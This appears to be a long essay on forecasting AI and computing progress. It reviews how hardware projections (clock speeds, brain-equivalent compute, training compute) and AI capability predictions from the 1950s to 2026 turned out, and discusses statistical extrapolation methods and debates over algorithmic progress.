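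Most of that error could come from the voltage. Switching at 1 volt takes (1/0.4)² = 6.25 times as much energy as switching at 0.4 volts. If everything else had matched the projection, a chip with the same power budget would have had to run 6.25 times slower, at 4.6 GHz.

The forecasters had already allowed for some slowing. Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, explains that clock speeds used to double with each generation of chips. A factor of 1.4 came from smaller transistors and another 1.4 from doing less work in each clock cycle, which was approaching a limit. The roadmap therefore kept only the factor from smaller transistors. The 2007 edition was the first to list heat among the reasons clock speeds could not keep rising as before. It started from 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8% a year, which gives 9.4 GHz in 2016, still more than twice the actual figure.

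ITRS called its numbers targets and warned readers not to assume they would be met. The 28.8 GHz figure also applied only to signals within a small part of the chip. For signals across the whole chip, Rusu (2001), in slides for Intel, shows an industry forecast of 2.7 GHz in 2008. That forecast turned out to be too low.

Because transistor counts kept rising, designers could put several processors on one chip. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units running at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed using less energy, as long as the work can be divided. Neural networks gained a great deal because most of their calculations can run side by side, while programs that had to run one step after another gained much less.

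A forecaster in 2001 who extended the trend in "computer speed" would have been badly wrong about clock speeds but nearly right about transistor counts. The two had risen together for decades, so past trends gave little reason to expect them to diverge. Measures of AI progress can also diverge, as test scores and pretraining loss did between GPT-4o and o3.

### Machines to match the brain

Some forecasters also projected when computers would match the human brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion calculations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

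Both milestones in the forecast arrived early. In 2003 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Apple computers into a machine that ran at 10.3 trillion calculations per second and cost about $5 million. Sony's PlayStation 5, released in 2020 at $500, has a peak speed of about 10.3 trillion calculations per second. Its graphics chip reaches that speed by doing thousands of similar calculations at once. A single processor core of the time executed tens of billions of instructions per second, so the same forecast for step-by-step computing would have failed.

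In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a figure of 10^16 calculations per second for the brain, a thousand times Moravec's. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed early in the 2010s and that $1,000 would buy it by around 2020. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011, as projected, but the price projection was too optimistic. NVIDIA's RTX 3080, a $700 graphics card from 2020, does about 30 trillion ordinary calculations per second, or 43 trillion per $1,000, which is less than 1/200 of the projected figure. Even counting the much less precise arithmetic that is often enough for running AI models, the card reached only about 1/30 of the projected speed per $1,000.

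Kurzweil assumed that the doubling time of computing power would keep shrinking. Long-run data did show this acceleration, but progress in the 2010s was too slow to continue it. Extending a curve that bends upwards is risky because a small error in the bend grows into a very large error in the projection.

The predictions about intelligence should be judged separately from those about hardware. Moravec expected humanlike machines to follow once the hardware was available. The hardware arrived early, but the Virginia Tech computer had nothing like human intelligence, and neither did supercomputers a hundred times faster a few years later. Kurzweil's date for human-level machine intelligence, 2029, has not yet arrived. If it proves right, it will be despite cheap hardware having been well behind schedule.

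One reason is that the speed needed to run a mind is a poor guide to the amount of calculation needed to create one. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. At Moravec's 10 trillion calculations per second, training it would take more than 60,000 years.

### Which formulas predict best?

Famous cases may not be typical, so statisticians have tested simple formulas on many technologies at once. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date, then compared its forecasts with what followed.

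They tested six formulas. These two matter most:

- Moore's law, in a general form, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year: cost = B × e^(−mt).
- Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, makes cost fall by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles: cost = B × (total production)^(−w).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. As with fitted ceilings, a closer match to past data did not mean a better forecast. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Another formula, with an extra term, did worse at long range.

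The two laws performed similarly because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 10% a year while total production doubles every three years, roughly the figures for solar panels at the time. Cost then falls by 27% with each doubling, and both laws give the same forecast. But if production slowed to one doubling every six years, Wright's law would predict a fall of only about 5% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 10%.

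The data contained too few such slowdowns to settle which law is right. This matters for AI because spending has grown along with results, so a chart of progress plotted against dates can't show whether progress depends on time or on spending. Any forecast that extends past the end of rapid spending growth has to assume one or the other.

### How fast does the error grow?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat each technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Every year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, μ, plus a random shock with a typical size of K. The shocks don't cancel out afterwards, so a bad year shifts the whole future path. If a forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, τ years ahead, is

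K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the last bracket comes from accumulated future shocks. The τ²/m comes from a small error in the estimated trend, whose effect grows with every year of the forecast. The shocks matter more at short range, but the trend error matters more once τ is larger than m, meaning the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

In 38 years of data on transistor prices, for example, the logarithm of the price fell by an average of 0.50 a year, or about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. With 37 yearly changes, the formula gives the errors in the third column below. Real errors were larger because good years tended to cluster together, as did bad years. The last two columns include the correction for this that Farmer and Lafond found to match their data.

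| Years ahead | Expected fall in price | Typical error, simple formula | Typical error, corrected | The same error in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 6 months |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 148-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 2.4 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.4-fold | 3.7 years |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | 9.5-fold | 22-fold | 6.2 years |

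"Typical" here means one standard deviation, so about a third of forecasts would miss by more. A 20-year price forecast could easily be six times too high or too low, but because the technology improves so quickly, the price would still reach the forecast level less than four years early or late.

If the noise is the same, the simple formula gives a typical 20-year error of 3.9-fold with a record of 37 yearly changes, but 13-fold with a record of seven. METR's data on time horizons are closer to the shorter record, going back about seven years.

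Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies, with more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with time much as the corrected formula predicts. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Forecasts beyond about 11 years were on average slightly too optimistic.

These results probably make extrapolation look more reliable than it is. The researchers began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to remove. The 40-year row above also goes beyond the range they tested. The method includes no limit on improvement, so it estimates how much a continuing trend is likely to vary, but not how likely the trend is to end permanently.

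### Training compute

Training compute has grown much faster than Moore's law because companies have also spent more. The 2022 projection by Epoch AI, in which compute keeps doubling every six months for another 8 to 18 years before slowing, rests on three scenarios for how quickly compute gets cheaper:

| Scenario | Years for compute to become ten times cheaper | Fast growth lasts until | Weight |
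|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware progress | 12 | about 2030 | 75% |
| Moderate | 7 | about 2034 | 20% |
| Fast | 4 | about 2040 | 5% |

In the slow scenario, the amount of compute a dollar buys grows about 1.2-fold each year. If training compute doubles every six months, it quadruples each year, so spending has to grow 3.3-fold annually. Spending on a training run would then rise from $10 million in 2022 to about $140 billion in 2030.

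Epoch AI called its numbers projections rather than predictions, partly because it thought Moore's law might break down. Its central figure for the largest model of 2025 was 8 × 10^25 calculations, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10^26, about six times the central figure and well above the range.

The projected growth rate was more accurate than the projected amount of compute. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4, compute rose 25-fold in 28 months, doubling every six months. The projection was too low mainly because it started too low. Counting back from its 2025 figure at that rate gives 5 × 10^24 FLOP for 2023, a quarter of what GPT-4 used.

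There is less public data for 2026, because most leading companies don't publish their training compute. The projection implies almost 3 × 10^26 for the year's largest model. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, which is consistent with the projection because it covers only the largest run anywhere. But the disclosure means that some of the most capable models no longer need the most training compute, so a forecaster could be right about compute and still misjudge what the best models can do.

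The assumption that growth will slow remains untested, because even in the earliest scenario the slowdown starts around 2030. In the central projection, compute reaches 5 × 10^28 calculations by then, about 100 times what Grok 4 used. It then grows another 5,600-fold over the next ten years, compared with a million-fold if it kept doubling every six months.

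## How did earlier projections of AI turn out?

Forecasters have predicted the abilities of AI less accurately than the hardware it runs on. The best-known projections from the 1950s to the 1980s overestimated how fast AI would progress. Since about 2013, underestimates have been more common.

### Four predictions for 1967

By 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had written the Logic Theorist with a colleague, Cliff Shaw. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a landmark work on the foundations of mathematics. Other researchers' programs played a fair game of checkers, designed small electric motors and composed music. In a lecture published in 1958 and quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon and Newell announced that machines could now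 think, learn and create. They made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion | 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996, if settling an old conjecture in algebra counts; 2026 at the latest |
| A computer will write music that critics value highly | No agreed date; in the 1990s a program's imitations of Bach fooled some audiences |
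| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them | Not yet |

In emails with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. They were a good list of things computers would eventually do, but the dates were wrong by decades, and dates are essential to a forecast of when AI will reach some level.

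Simon and Newell justified their dates by "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". They had a handful of programs, but no measure of that speed and no way to tell how much harder the remaining problems were. According to Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, some early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would understand the core of human intelligence.

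The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing ever better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994 (give or take ten years), 16 years later than his first estimate.

### The perceptron and the expert system

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple images. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected it to become a machine that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper also reported a prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and instantly translate speech.

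In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained why the simplest perceptrons could not learn even some very easy rules. Such a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum is above a threshold. Suppose it should output yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight alone must then be above the threshold, but their sum must not be. The threshold can't be negative, because the output has to be no when both inputs are off. But two numbers that are each above a threshold of zero or more add up to more than that threshold, so no choice of weights works.

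Networks with more layers avoid this problem, as Minsky and Papert noted, but nobody yet had a good way to train them, and computers were far too slow. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers abandoned much of this work. Hardware improved about 50,000-fold in the following decades. Neural networks took off around 2012, once researchers ran them on graphics chips, and they now recognise faces and translate speech. The enthusiasts of 1958 had the right method but expected these results about half a century too soon.

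Expert systems had quick commercial success but little afterwards. These programs applied rules that engineers had collected from human specialists. Muehlhauser cites one at the Digital Equipment Corporation that configured customers' orders and was saving an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. By 1988 the company had 40 expert systems, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan had announced a ten-year project to build intelligent computers.

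A chart of expert systems in use would have risen steeply through most of the 1980s, but it would not have shown the work of writing rules by hand for each new subject and revising thousands of them whenever products changed. Companies lost interest around the end of the decade, and the Japanese project closed without producing the machines it had promised. But Muehlhauser points out that most of the excitement concerned useful products for narrow tasks, so expectations overshot by less than Simon and Newell's had.

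### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI forecasts in the mid-1960s. He later called their central mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that an early success must be the first step on a continuous path to the goal. Someone trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree could also report steady progress, but only as far as the top branch.

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes both that the trend will continue and that the measured quantity leads to human-level AI. Dreyfus doubted the second assumption for the programs of his time, because he thought human skill rested largely on intuition and recognition that nobody could write down as rules.

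Later events supported him on rule-based programs, which worked on simplified problems but which researchers could not extend to messy everyday problems. But the same argument would have been wrong about the perceptron. Its early successes were modest and its failures were proven, yet today's systems descend from it.

Chess shows that the answer also depends on the goal. Dreyfus had been scathing about chess programs, and in 1967 one of them, Mac Hack, beat him. Thirty years of faster and better search then led from programs like Mac Hack to Deep Blue. But Deep Blue could only play chess, so this work produced a chess champion without leading toward general intelligence.

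Dreyfus was therefore right that early success doesn't guarantee later success, but we can't tell from his objection which approaches will fail. A critic who applies it to language models has to give a reason why they would stall, as Minsky and Papert did for simple perceptrons, and then check whether modified models would avoid the problem. Muehlhauser guesses that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in the 1960s, but isn't sure.

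### Why chess was easier to forecast

Chess players have numerical ratings based on their results against each other. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. Programs that played in human tournaments had ratings too. Mac Hack's was about 1,500 in 1967, and a program called Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983, a gain of 47 points a year. Kasparov's rating in the mid-1990s was about 2,800. A straight line through the two programs' ratings reaches that level around the end of 1994, less than three years before Deep Blue beat him.

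Forecasters at the time did about as well. In 1990, Ray Kurzweil extended the trend and expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by 2000. *ComputerChess History*, written before the 1997 match, predicted that Kasparov would stay ahead of computers for a few more years. Yet in 1989 Kasparov had easily won both games against Deep Thought, the best program of the day, so anyone judging by that result alone could have expected him to stay ahead for a long time.

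The trend also had a known cause. Experiments with Belle in the early 1980s showed that a program gained about 200 points on average for each extra half-move it searched ahead, although the gains shrank at greater depths. Each extra half-move took about six times as much calculation. At the pace of Moore's law, computers became six times faster every four to five years, enough for a gain of roughly 40 to 50 points a year.

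Simon and Newell had none of this in 1957. The most important difference may be that Kasparov's rating put the target on the same scale as the measurements. Human-level AI has no such number, as Ord points out about time horizons.

### A forecast that deep learning would become too expensive

Thompson and colleagues also tried to base a forecast on measurements. They drew on 1,058 papers and compared the error rates of neural networks with the computing power used. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the required computing rose roughly with the 14th power of performance. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% improves performance by a factor of 2.3, so it would take about 2.3^14, or 116,000, times as much computing. If training a model to the 11.5% error rate cost $1 million in 2020, training one to 5% would cost about $100 billion.

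An exponential formula fitted the past data about equally well, but its projections were completely different:

| ImageNet error rate | Training cost, power law | Training cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 11.5% (2020) | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5% | $100 billion | $10^19 |
| 1% | $10^20 | $10^112 |

For comparison, the world economy produces about $10^14 a year. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress along current lines was becoming "economically, technically, and environmentally unsustainable", and that researchers would soon have to find much more efficient methods.

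Some of the targets were poor. Several percent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so a 5% error rate may be close to the best possible score. MS COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, is a fairer check. Researchers cut the error rate on it from 46.7% in 2020 to about 34% in 2023. By the paper's power law, this should have taken more than 10^29 calculations, hundreds of times as many as xAI used to train Grok 4 in 2025.

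Thompson and colleagues were right that developers would need far more computing power. The compute used for the largest training runs grew more than a thousandfold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. But Thompson and colleagues underestimated how much companies would spend on compute once the models earned money. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026.

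They also had an estimate that algorithms were improving at a rate equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute every three years, but doubted that it applied to the best models. Their warning was about progress "along current lines", so a supporter could say that better methods arrived, as the paper recommended. That defence works for the cost table, but not for the claim that computing costs would soon hold the field back.

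### Why Cotra's forecast ran late

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra forecast AI progress from growth in compute. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model as capable as a person, using several comparisons with biology, such as the calculations a human brain performs. The most extreme comparison used all the calculations in all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45. Cotra then estimated how quickly developers' effective compute would grow and arrived at a central date in the 2050s.

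Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He thinks the strange-looking biological comparisons mattered little, because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out. The growth rates mattered much more:

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
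| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about 12 orders of magnitude. At a steady 3.6-fold a year that takes 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 12. Correcting only the figure for algorithms brings it down to 13 years, while correcting only physical compute leaves it at 18. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years partly because the report expected spending growth to slow.)

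Cotra based the figure for algorithmic progress mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then lowered the estimate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on narrow problems with clear tests than they would on general intelligence. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more left to improve. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least attention.

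The true figure is still uncertain. Patel and Han's experiments with small models gave only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, and with the later estimate for physical compute, the 12 orders of magnitude would take 14 years, so Cotra's forecast would still have been late.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. Cotra might have offset a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom, because only one study of algorithmic progress existed. Cotra's report does mention another, from 2013, which a colleague read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. That study would not have supported a threefold gain a year either, so Alexander's answer holds up reasonably well.

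Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that the model used single numbers for core quantities such as the growth in efficiency. If Cotra had entered a range for each, the model would have assigned early dates a higher probability.

Nobody can yet check Cotra's predicted date for human-level AI. Alexander tests Cotra's inputs against later data, but he compares the date only with other people's current forecasts. If human-level AI arrives in the 2050s, he will have marked down a correct forecast.

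### Economists and the AI of their day

Some forecasters went wrong by assuming that future AI would have the same abilities as present AI, only cheaper and better. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) gives several examples from economics. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers would do best at tasks whose rules a programmer could specify. Neural networks then learned many tasks whose rules nobody can write down. In the late 2010s, when most commercial systems classified or predicted things, the book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. A few years later, people were using AI to write programs and draw pictures.

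Frey and Osborne expected too little of AI in some respects, but they also put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. They misjudged which kinds of tasks would be automated and overestimated how quickly it would happen.

Erdil mainly criticizes a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of it would be worthwhile, or 4.6% of all work. He then multiplies this by the roughly 15% that automation would cut from the cost of that work, which gives 0.7%.

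If AI became able to affect 60% of work, and automating 80% of that were worthwhile, the same method would give about 7%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that AI's abilities stay at their 2024 level. That assumption may still prove harmless, since Todd notes that AI had no large effect on output or employment by late 2026.

Erdil accepts that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already partly do. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to ask what resources the human brain needs for them. Cotra took this approach, so it can also produce dates decades apart, depending on the inputs.

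### A famous study and its spreadsheet

Judging how accurate AI forecasts usually are requires looking at many of them. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, and the results often differed by 50 years or more.

They also tested two popular theories. One is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory, that people always predict AI is about 20 years away, fit the predictions better. About a third of them, 34 of 95, were for 16 to 25 years in the future.

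The paper became known for another result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column used to separate 62 "experts" from 33 "non-experts" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title.

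Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's background, and the groups did differ:

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are tiny, and the table measures optimism rather than accuracy. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimists are more likely to become experts and to get their predictions published. Muehlhauser calculates that about 70% of the forecasts in this database came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one interviewer's series of conversations.

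The study could also identify predictions that were too early, but not ones that were too late. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so the fifteen predictions whose dates had passed were all too early. A prediction that was 40 years too late could not yet have been shown to be wrong.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Most were for specific results, so the scoring could reveal both overestimates and underestimates.

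| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
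| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

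AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. The 2054 figure is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and Todd himself had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted this progress in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often set his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising by equal amounts. On a curve that rises by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so very low scores can be only a few doublings away from high ones.

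Another group of forecasters did much better over one of those years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 too low on a test of simple computer use. They expected a higher score for 2025 than Todd expected for 2026, so it is too broad to conclude that forecasters underestimated AI, even for this period.

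Forecasters in an earlier contest also had mixed results. They expected AI to score 57% on the MMLU benchmark by June 2022, but the actual score was 68%, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. However, they slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

Most forecasters were also overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

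### How much can this record support?

People remember bold claims better than cautious ones. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. The quotation is still famous, but Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser found many other errors in the article. Far fewer people cite a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Armstrong and Sotala's database appears to count the whole survey as one prediction.

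The same selection affects recent scorecards. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most publicized predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd found the reverse over many of the same years, mainly because his questions came from surveys and forecasting panels rather than headlines.

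Vague definitions make it uncertain how accurate earlier forecasts were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey in which 352 experts estimated dates for 32 milestones, and judged their overall timing "just right". But readers of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey* could not agree on whether AI had reached some of the milestones, such as translating as well as a bilingual person. The problem is worse for human-level AI, where a forecast could be exactly right under one definition and decades wrong under another. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

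The forecasts also amount to far fewer independent cases than their number suggests. Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky belonged to one small research community and drew on the same early programs. The cost projection by Thompson and colleagues, Cotra's growth rates, the logistic curve of early 2026 and most of the failed forecasts in Todd's table all underestimated the same boom. When progress accelerates, a hundred earlier forecasts can fail together, and their failure is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. Counted this way, the history of AI offers perhaps three or four separate tests.

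These are too few cases to justify a standing correction in either direction. Adding decades to every AI forecast because of what happened in the 1960s would have been badly wrong for mathematics in 2026, and so would expecting AI sooner than forecasters said in 1957 because of what happened in 2026. Cotra lowered the estimate for algorithms out of caution, which was reasonable given the evidence in 2020 but made the forecast worse.

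## How do beliefs about the power of ideas change a forecast?

Cotra's 2020 forecast predicted dates that were too late, largely because of its estimate of how much algorithms improve each year. Forecasters still disagree about that rate. It matters little for short forecasts, since anyone can extend the combined trend in compute and algorithms without separating the two, but it matters a great deal for forecasts that run past the point where companies can keep adding hardware.

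Suppose effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, and then physical compute stops growing. The growth rate after that depends on how much of the tenfold growth came from ideas. Growth factors multiply but their logarithms add, so forecasters use logarithms to divide the growth between ideas and physical compute. If ideas supplied 30% of the growth, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, each year, and if they supplied 70%, it would grow by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5.

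| Share of growth from ideas | Yearly growth without new hardware | Growth over five years | Time to grow 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0-fold | 32-fold | 17 years |
| 45% | 2.8-fold | 180-fold | 11 years |
| 70% | 5.0-fold | 3,200-fold | 7 years |

If hardware kept growing, the 100,000-fold increase would take five years. The middle row uses the share implied by Genewein and colleagues' three growth factors. The other two rows are also close to current estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a range of 31% to 71% for the share of growth in METR's time horizon that came from algorithms. After five years, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 100, although both fit the same past trend.

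The table is based on the assumptions that, without new hardware, researchers would keep producing ideas at the same rate and those ideas would be worth just as much. There is evidence against both.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how intelligence works could multiply a system's ability, and that hardware and stored knowledge mattered much less. In his view, an AI that began to find such insights itself might go from modest ability to far beyond human level within weeks or even hours.

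Hanson thought that ability comes from many separate tools and much accumulated knowledge, which many teams would build up gradually. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he points to evidence from other fields. The most cited research papers receive only a small share of all citations, and in a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, the biggest jumps account for a small share of the total improvement.

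Hanson calls this "lumpiness", and it affects how seriously a forecaster should take early dates. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it needs one insight that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% within a decade. If it instead needs 100 smaller advances, one after another, each as unpredictable as that insight but taking only two years on average, the average wait is still 200 years. But the actual wait will typically differ from that average by only about 20 years, and the chance of finishing within a decade is practically zero.

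In the interview, Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At a constant rate, going from zero to human ability would take 200 to 400 years. But if progress compounds, as it did for the test scores that Todd misjudged, a field at 5% needs only a little over four doublings to reach 100%.

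Later events favoured Hanson on resources. Yudkowsky had dismissed the idea of simply making neural networks larger, and thought the right program could run a human-level mind on a home computer of the time, but the systems that succeeded needed data centres to train. Hanson was wrong, though, about how machines would acquire knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. Language models instead learn from text, and one general design now handles translation, programming and pictures. AI settled a major open problem in mathematics only seven years after Hanson's interview, so a wait of a century or more now looks very unlikely.

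The sudden leap Yudkowsky predicted has not happened either. He expected it only once AI could improve itself, so the years since 2008 are a weak test of his prediction. Readers still disagree about who did better, partly because the two men made very few dated predictions in hundreds of pages.

### Compute, research and overlooked ideas

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, described what he called a bitter lesson from 70 years of AI research. Researchers kept building human knowledge of chess, speech or vision into their programs, but general methods that could use more computation kept beating those programs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* connects the lesson to language models, which developers improved by making them bigger.

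Sutton's essay gives no date for human-level AI, but it suggests that forecasters watch the supply of compute, which worked well over the next few years. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, but that after GPT-3 he knew exactly what to do with one. Ideas still matter on Sutton's view, because somebody has to come up with the methods that turn more compute into more ability.

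Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the constraint on progress has changed again. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. He expects a system that learns as well as a person does in five to 20 years. A wide range fits his belief, since nobody can predict when a discovery will come. He may have dated the end of scaling too early, because the loss of OpenAI's models fell unusually fast in 2026, probably in large part because of a delayed scale-up.

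In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that researchers can still find a new architecture (the basic layout of a network) that improves on today's as much as today's improved on the one before. Marcus takes this as a sign that insiders are losing faith in scaling, but Altman could expect current designs to keep improving and still want a better one.

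Pachocki expects ideas to have the largest effect in the shortest time. According to Free Press Journal, he argues that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He compares this to the sudden run of mathematical results from OpenAI's models. His colleague Boaz Barak, quoted by thezvi, reasons that clever ideas lower a model's loss, and that models with lower loss are better at finding clever ideas.

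The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, while a developer has to train models to test a pretraining idea. If the idea helps only large models, tests on small ones won't reveal its value.

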